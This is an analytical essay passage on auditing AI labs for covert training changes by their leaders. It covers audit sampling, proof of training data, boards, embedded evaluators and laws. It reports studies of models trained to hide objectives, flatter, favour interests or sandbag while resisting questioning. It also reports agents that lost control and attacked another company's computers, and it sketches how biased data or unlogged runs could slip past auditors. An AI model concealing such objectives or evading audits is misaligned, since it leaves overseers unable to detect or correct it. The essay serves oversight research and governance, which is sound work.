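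A busy lab may make thousands of changes a year, so the auditor needs a way to pick out the suspicious ones. Several features that the PCAOB associates with false journal entries also apply to training changes.

| Journal entry | Change to training |
|---|---|
| It affects a seldom-used account | It affects code or data that staff rarely touch |
| Its author does not normally make entries | Its author is an executive or works on another team |
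| Someone made it after the books had closed | Someone made it between the last safety test and the release |
| It has little or no explanation | Its only description is "data refresh" |
| It fell outside normal business, where the usual controls may not apply | It went through an emergency procedure that skips review |

The PCAOB also mentions automatic reports of entries that a company's software refused to accept. A lab could keep a similar list of rejected changes. If one reviewer rejected a change and another approved it a week later, the auditor would have good reason to ask why. Such a list would have exposed what happened at WorldCom, where general accounting bypassed an employee who refused to release $370 million.

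The author's name may become less informative as AI agents do more of the work. If an agent made the change, the auditor needs to know who instructed it, and the lab has to keep the instruction too.

A careful executive can avoid most of these filters. For example, the founder who wants her chatbot to recommend her own clinics could have her engineer mix 3,000 conversations that favour them into a routine batch of 200,000 about health, and add the batch in an ordinary month. The change would look normal unless the auditor read some of those conversations or asked where they had come from.

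### One improper change in 2,000

Suppose a lab makes 2,000 changes in a year, one of them is improper, and the auditor has time to examine 100.

| Situation | Chance that the auditor examines the improper change |
|---|---|
| She picks 100 at random from all 2,000 | 5% |
| Risk criteria narrow the log to 150 changes, including the improper one, and she picks 100 of those | 67% |
| Nobody logged the improper change | 0% |

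The criteria don't have to be very good to be worth using. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of flagging the improper change, she would reach it 6.7% of the time, slightly more often than with a random sample. Her chances also improve if the scheme takes several steps. With five improper changes, all logged, she would reach at least one 23% of the time with a random sample, and more than 99% of the time if the criteria had flagged all five.

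An incomplete log reduces the chance of finding an improper change much more than a limited sample does. An executive who can order an engineer to make a change can probably also order someone to keep it out of the log. If there is only a 30% chance that the improper change was logged, the 67% chance of finding it by examining 100 of the 150 flagged changes falls to 20%. Examining all 150 raises that to only 30%, whereas making certain that the log is complete would bring it back to 67%.

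These are only the chances of reaching the change. The auditor still has to recognise it as improper.

### Checking that the log is complete

An auditor can check a training log for gaps roughly as she checks a ledger against its opening and closing balances. The starting weights, the data, the order of the data and the settings nearly determine a model's final weights. If an auditor repeats the logged training and gets clearly different weights, somebody left something out of the log or changed it.

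Repeating a large training run in full would be extremely expensive. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) discusses a cheaper method, in which the developer saves snapshots of the weights at regular intervals and the checker repeats only some of the segments between them. If one of 1,000 segments contains secret training, repeating 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. That is no better than the random sample of logged changes, but it works even when nobody logged the secret training, because repeating the segment with the logged data would not reproduce the next snapshot. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, is often cheap enough to repeat in full.

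Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call any procedure of this kind a "proof of training data" if it lets a developer convince a checker which data produced a model. They developed two techniques that make cheating harder:

- The developer commits in advance to the number that determines the random choices made in training, so that it cannot pick a convenient one later.
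- The checker exploits the fact that a model temporarily fits recent examples unusually well. If a snapshot does not fit the data that the developer says it has just used, the developer's account is probably false.

In experiments, these methods caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all those known from earlier research. But an AI lab's leader employs people who could invent new ways to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed proof of training among the tools for a level of auditing that was not yet feasible.

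Secrecy is another obstacle. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* points out that a developer would probably refuse to show its data, weights and settings to the checker. An auditor who works inside the lab, on computers that cannot send anything out, could avoid part of this problem.

Even a perfect proof would establish only that the log matches the model. If the founder's engineer had logged the 3,000 conversations about her clinics as ordinary health data, the proof would succeed, and someone would still have to read the data. The auditor must also check that users receive the model she audited. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing the digital fingerprints of the tested and released models, which are short codes calculated from their weights. Theranos passed proficiency tests on machines that it did not use when running the same tests for patients, and an AI lab could similarly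 have one version of a model audited and release another.

### Past safety judgements

Before a lab releases a model, staff judge how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work. These judgements are estimates, like the amount a manufacturer sets aside for repairs, and the lab's leaders may strongly prefer one answer. An auditor could keep a copy of each judgement and compare it with what happened after the release.

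Suppose that before each of 20 releases, a lab estimates a 5% chance that it will have to withdraw or repair the model within six months. If those estimates are sound, about one of the 20 models should need withdrawal or repair. If five or more do, luck is a poor explanation, because independent events with a 5% chance would produce such a result only about 0.3% of the time.

The comparison is slow, however, because 20 major releases take about six years at the interval of roughly 110 days that Gomez and colleagues cite. An auditor could learn more from each release if the lab also recorded more specific predictions, such as the share of harmful requests that its filters would let through.

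Honest predictions may also repeatedly turn out too optimistic, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards after its release. The auditor can allow for this by testing the old model with only the methods known when the lab made its prediction. If the safeguards still do much worse than the lab claimed, new attack methods cannot be the reason.

Gomez and colleagues propose a related test that doesn't require hindsight. The auditor looks for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or exceeded the lab's stated limits. This would reveal a leader who overruled the safety staff on the record. Comparing judgements with results could also reveal that the staff had started giving the answers their leader wanted. Neither test helps much against a secret loyalty, because the safety staff may not know about it.

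### Runs outside the plan

A lab has many more models than the public sees. Brundage and colleagues list research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They warn that an audit can be right about a lab's best-known model and still misrepresent the lab as a whole.

For each model or training run outside the normal plan, an auditor could ask who approved it, what it is for, and who benefits, as she would for an unusual transaction. A version of the model that only the chief executive's office uses, and that lacks the usual restrictions, would deserve a close look, as would a change that the lab reversed shortly before an audit and restored afterwards. The PCAOB gives a similar warning sign in accounting, where a company makes a deal just before the end of a period and unwinds it soon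 after.

These questions will produce many false alarms at a research lab, which tries unusual things every day, whereas a manufacturer has a fairly clear idea of its normal business. Requiring a one-line purpose and a named approver for every training run would be a modest burden and would at least give the auditor something to compare with the result.

The auditor first has to know that the training run took place. Brundage and colleagues recommend compute accounting, tracking a lab's computing power to check that the lab used it as claimed. If the lab rents its computers, the auditor can ask the cloud provider how much computing power it supplied. She could also compare the lab's data records with invoices from the companies and contractors that sold it the data.

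Comparing a compute provider's records with a lab's logs works much better for detecting large secret training runs than small ones. Suppose the provider supplied 10 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) and the lab's logs cover 9.9 million. Idle machines and failed jobs might account for the 1% gap. A secret run of 3 million chip-hours would be too large to fit in that gap, but a fine-tuning run of 2,000 chip-hours, or 0.02% of the total, would easily fit. Any measurement error large enough to cover a small run creates the same problem.

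The outside record must also be independent of the lab. A lab that owns its data centres keeps the records of their use, and a cloud provider that has invested in a lab may not want to expose that lab. Wirecard's auditor received false confirmations from people who were supposed to be independent of the company.

### Testing models for hidden objectives

An auditor who cannot trust the records can also test the finished model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored during training and to conceal that objective. They then had four teams investigate the model without knowing what the objective was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it, though the teams did not all have the same access to the model. Methods that examine a model's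 inner workings could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

Four teams and one model are too few to give a success rate. In another such exercise, which Sheshadri and colleagues also cite, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI system so they could repeat the exercise many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and trained the models not to confess. The automated auditor investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

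The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write many fragments of text for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The continuations sometimes revealed what the tested model did not disclose in conversation. Tools for examining the model's inner workings helped less, and one of them, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3% because the model began to claim faults it did not have.

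The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which type a model with a real secret loyalty would resemble, and an executive with skilled staff would presumably aim for the hardest.

One of the 14 behaviours somewhat resembles loyalty to a lab's leaders. Models with this behaviour gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found it through conversation alone. But when the auditor used a tool that had the model write the user's side, the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of these models.

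These success rates could be too low or too high for a real audit. The automated auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. But every model in the benchmark was hiding something, and a real auditor would not know whether there was anything to find. The published rates also do not measure how often an auditor would accuse an honest model.

A clean test therefore provides only modest reassurance. Suppose a board thinks there is a 5% chance that its lab's model has a hidden loyalty, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor would detect an existing loyalty 58% of the time and finds none, the board can lower its estimate to about 2.2%. If she would detect it only 22.2% of the time, the estimate should still be about 3.9%.

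Auditors may have a better chance of detecting a secret loyalty by examining training records than by questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning rarely revealed a narrow secret loyalty, even when testers knew whom it served, while checks of the training data did flag it. But those checks need the data actually used in training, so they too depend on a complete record.

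### Auditors inside the lab

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes that AI labs set up an internal audit team independent of senior managers and reporting directly to the board. The team could give directors a more accurate picture of the lab's risks and take reports from whistleblowers. The article also warns that senior managers can capture such a team. WorldCom ran this risk by having its internal auditors report largely to the finance chief.

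Gomez and colleagues worked out how a lab might run such a team. An audit staffed entirely by employees protects the lab's secrets, but outsiders may not trust it. An outside firm looks more independent, but the lab has to share sensitive material with it, and the firm knows less about how the lab works. The researchers favour having an in-house chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists, and showing the most sensitive material only to the internal auditors.

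That arrangement makes sense for guarding secrets, but it depends on the chief auditor's independence. If the lab's leader can choose or dismiss her, he can influence what the specialists see. The PCAOB requires auditors to report fraud by senior managers directly to the audit committee. A lab's auditors would need a similar rule, though it would do little against a founder who controls the board.

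Timing is also a problem, because companies typically audit their high-risk areas once a year, while a lab may release several major models in that time. Gomez and colleagues suggest unscheduled reviews lasting six to eight weeks, along with continuous automated checks. They note that someone has to oversee the automated checks as well, and that this person may also work for the leader.

### Auditors from outside

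Brundage and colleagues define four levels of outside audit, which differ in how much the auditors see and how much they take on trust. The dates given for the levels are estimates from January 2026, and those for the upper two assume that significant investment begins soon.

| Level | Duration | What it can detect | What it may miss | When it might be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment | Already in use |
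| 2 | Months or more | Carelessness, and gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

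The recommended audit level is 1 for advanced AI in general, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. Both are poorly suited to detecting override by a lab's leader, because even at level 2 the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. These audits may well catch a careless team, but a leader who keeps a training run out of the company's records could pass.

Starting at level 3, the auditors would see all of a lab's activities, follow major decisions as the lab makes them and search automatically for undisclosed training. Someone other than the lab would have to pay them. At level 4, they would also inspect data centres at short notice, test samples of hardware for tampering and offer rewards to people who reveal hidden computing power.

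Building the verification tools and persuading labs to open their records are harder problems than paying for audits. Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 perhaps $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. That is little for a company that spends billions on computers. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data suggests that a lab can give outsiders considerable access, but it examined the pace of AI development, not whether training followed the rules.

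Labs may also refuse to give auditors access. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company withholds access without a good reason. Arthur Andersen did not do so when WorldCom refused to open its ledger.

### What counts as material

Financial auditors can express in money how large an error must be to count as material, but auditors of model training have no agreed equivalent. Without one, two competent auditors could find the same unapproved change and disagree about whether the lab should pass.

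Computing power is the easiest candidate to measure. Brundage and colleagues give an example of a level 3 conclusion in which auditors confirm that there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold. But a run's size is a poor guide to its effect. Sheshadri and colleagues gave some of their models hidden behaviours with only 6,000 training conversations, half of them ordinary.

An auditor could instead measure how often a change affects the model's answers. That rate depends on who is asking, and its importance depends on how many people use the model. If a chatbot steers one conversation in 10,000 towards the founder's clinics, a tester may never notice, but at 100 million conversations a day, the chatbot would give biased advice in 10,000 conversations daily.

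Under the IAASB's revised fraud standard, even a small fraud by a senior manager ordinarily counts as material. If a leader at a lab ordered a concealed departure from approved training, the lab's auditors could likewise report it, whatever its size. They would not have to measure its effect on the model, but they would have to show who gave the order. They would still need a reporting threshold for small changes made by anyone else.

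## Who can check an AI lab's leadership

An auditor who finds that a lab's leader secretly changed a model's training has to report it to someone who can act. At OpenAI and Anthropic, directors or trustees have formal powers over the chief executive. At Meta and xAI, the person in charge also controls the votes that choose the directors. In 2026 governments and labs added outside evaluators, audits and reporting rules, but few of these target a leader who departs from approved training.

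### Five questions

The same five questions apply to a board, an auditor or a regulator:

1. Who appoints it? People tend to be loyal to whoever gave them their job.
2. Who can dismiss it? Elizabeth Holmes could replace a laboratory director who objected.
3. What can it see? Arthur Andersen could not find false entries in a ledger that WorldCom kept from it.
4. Can it stop a training run? If it can only comment, the leader still decides.
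5. Whom must it tell? A report that goes only to the chief executive is useless against the chief executive.

A board can stop a covert change only if it sees the change, acts on it, and makes its decision hold, so a weakness at any one step limits the whole check. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chances of the three steps succeeding are 50%, 80% and 50%. The board then stops the change 20% of the time. If it were certain to see the change, that would rise only to 40%, unless the board also became more willing to act or better able to make its decision hold. At OpenAI in 2023, the board acted, but its decision did not hold.

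### The boards and the trust

| Question | OpenAI Foundation's board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Boards of Meta and of xAI's owner, SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Its own directors | Its own trustees | Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Elon Musk at SpaceX, through their votes |
| Who can dismiss it? | Its own directors | Its trustees choose successors, but a large majority of shareholders can change its powers | Zuckerberg and Musk |
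| What can it see? | What managers provide, and some evaluators' reports | What the company provides, including notice of some major decisions | What managers provide |
| Can it stop a training run? | Yes, through the company it controls | Only through the directors it elects | On paper, but the controlling holder can replace the directors |
| Whom must it tell? | No general duty to tell outsiders about a change to training | The same | The same |

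The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, the company that develops the models. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can replace them. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is not on the committee but sits on the Foundation's board.

A committee that reviews only releases does little about models that a lab uses only internally. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model for his own staff's work would not need the committee's approval. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that a lab could accumulate power undetected by using its best systems itself. It recommended that each lab share information about these systems with government agencies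 and set up a board to oversee their internal use.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. They are therefore less beholden to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, than most directors are to their own chief executives. But the trustees cannot order engineers to stop a training run. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them, and by then the run might be over.

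Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Policy for managing severe risks from its models. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps, and drops an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic made this change openly, so it was not management override, but it shows that a company can loosen its own policy when the policy becomes inconvenient. The policy also mainly addresses dangerous models, rather than leaders who secretly depart from approved training.

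Zuckerberg holds about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. A controlling owner can halt a dangerous training run without asking any investor, so control by one owner isn't worse for every kind of safety problem. But it gives no protection if the owner ordered the improper training.

### Altman's dismissal and return

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On paper the directors were in a very strong position, because they chose their own successors and investors had no vote. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people who did not work there, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

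The board's decision to remove Altman lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because they would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned on November 22, and of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

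The board did badly on two of the five questions because it saw too little and told too few people. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. The directors gave employees almost no evidence for their decision, so employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details. A review by the law firm WilmerHale for the new board found in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety.

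So the episode is not a case of a board catching an override. Directors who could prove that a chief executive had secretly retrained a model might well have kept the staff's support. But they would have needed evidence, and the employees best placed to supply it stood to lose money if the company fell apart.

Nvidia had a similar reversal in November 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 during a national security scandal, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the board said on November 17 that it did not intend to bring him back. It reinstated him within a week, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. At OpenAI, the pressure on the board had come from employees and an investor.

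### The White House Accord

Six weeks before Huang resigned, Nvidia had signed an agreement that relies heavily on boards. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists its four layers:

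- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these.

These layers resemble the controls on a public company's accounts, but no law like the Sarbanes-Oxley Act backs them. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also names no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its auditor and decide what the auditor sees. The four layers don't give the auditor the power to stop a training run or require it to report to anyone beyond the board.

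The accord mentions training, but its wording is better suited to catching models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. It asks for controls to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. It names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems. A chatbot secretly trained on its founder's orders to recommend her own clinics would be behaving as she intended. The accord does not require auditors to compare a model's training with what the lab's committee approved.

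The board committee is the most useful safeguard against management override, but how useful it is depends on the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the directors from whom the committee is drawn.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei proposed on September 12 that labs let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, but by December the two companies had acted quite differently.

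Anthropic began giving this access to METR in October. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It added that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction.

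Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. The company is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier.

On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, the organisations may see source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

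| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own controls, and whether training encourages this | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | At first, only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of models after training | It may not publish results on internal-only models |
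| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms for outside assessors are better than those it offered a year earlier. The sample contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit controls the content of its report, apart from redactions, and will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so a chief executive could not keep them from the Foundation's directors. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*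 (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the limits on its work as essential.

But Transluce also calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves individual evaluators in many cases and sets different terms for each organisation. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral critic, but Transluce's own account of its terms supports much of the complaint. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the pilots may well satisfy the White House Accord, but concludes that they fall short of what Altman promised in September.

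The most important restriction for management override is that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that the chief executive ordered an unapproved change. OpenAI, which the chief executive runs, can decline to confirm it. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined, which gives readers some warning but doesn't tell them what the engineer said. Apollo could avoid this restriction by finding the change in the training data, if OpenAI has agreed to show it the relevant data.

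None of the four pilots sets out to test whether leaders kept to approved training. Apollo comes closest, because it will look at training data and records of interventions in training, but it is testing whether models work against their developers. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive might not count, because the chief executive is one of those developers. METR has wider access at Anthropic and its staff can look around, so they are more likely to discover unapproved training by accident. However, METR's assessments are still about risk from models, and its access depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

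### State and European law

Laws could make such access compulsory. The main ones of 2026 differ in whom they involve and how close they come to training.

| Law | What it adds | Does it cover training integrity? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent safety audits from 2028 | Not as an aim, though an auditor might come across a problem |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules on who may verify or audit AI systems | No; they concern the auditors |
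| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports, from January 1, 2027 | Only if improper training leads to a severe risk or incident |
| EU AI Act | Powers to demand documents, test models and order withdrawals | In part, through documentation of training |

Illinois goes furthest among the states by requiring a yearly outside audit, but the audit could still miss a covert change to training at a lab that otherwise followed its published safety plan. Crowell & Moring describes California's new laws as creating a process for validating AI auditors, which should make it harder for a lab to hire an incompetent or compliant one. However, those laws don't determine what information an auditor can see.

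New York's law depends on what the company reports. A leader who has hidden a change from his own staff is unlikely to report it to the state. Favouring one owner's clinics would also fall outside the law's definition of a catastrophe.

The EU's rules come closest to covering training integrity. Companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must document how they trained each model, where the data came from and what they designed the model to optimise for, and give these records to the European Commission on request. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can test a model itself or through independent experts, ask for access to source code, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A leader who hid a change to training would have to give the Commission misleading documents,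 which is itself grounds for a fine.

That is a real deterrent, but the Commission does not routinely audit training logs, so it needs a reason to request them. It can order a model off the European market but cannot stop a training run in California. The rules may also not cover models that a lab uses only internally. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read broadly enough to include internal use, but a court might disagree.

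### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed a federal law on advanced AI by the start of December 2026. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced in July and would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it. The new version would preempt only weaker state laws and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Those audits could matter for management override, because a leader needs the fewest human helpers when AI systems do much of the work.

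Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for safety rules but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill of its own, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to tell it within 72 hours of completing an assessment if they found an imminent risk. The department could then ask a judge to suspend the model. The bill is better than the accord at settling whom an evaluator must tell and who can stop the lab. But it covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and only above a threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed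 or seriously injured. The third category would not include a model that faithfully serves its developer's chief executive. The labs could also pay the evaluators, as companies pay their auditors, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

### Whether to rely on company governance

The best argument for relying on a lab's own board is that it can order a training run to stop the same afternoon. It can also look at secrets that would be dangerous to publish. A regulator would need time to understand what it was looking at and, under Anthropic's proposal, would also need a judge.

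Governments also have their own interests. According to CNA, the US government banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Whatever the merits of those decisions, a government with that much power over a lab could press it to change a model in the government's favour. Independent directors might then defend the approved training against that pressure.

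But boards have failed in the cases that matter most here. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman but could not make the decision last, and the directors of Meta and SpaceX keep their seats only as long as the controlling shareholder allows. A lab may also fail to follow its own rules. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its AI agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies and lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The alleged failures are carelessness rather than management override. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

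The same complaint also suggests that outsiders can do only so much. The attorney general does not depend on OpenAI for his job and, unlike an embedded evaluator, he can issue subpoenas. He alleges that the company still answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A lab can resist an outsider with legal powers for months, while an embedded evaluator may see the records but has to leave if the lab withdraws its consent.

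Company governance is therefore a reasonable first defence if the chief executive cannot replace the directors and they get information he has not filtered. At a founder-controlled lab it offers little protection, so oversight of the leadership depends almost entirely on outside checks. The most useful changes would be fairly small. METR has proposed that labs let evaluators interview staff in private. If evaluators could also publish what they learn in those interviews without the company's confirmation, and had to tell a regulator about any concealed change by a senior leader, an engineer with evidence against the chief executive would have somewhere to take it.
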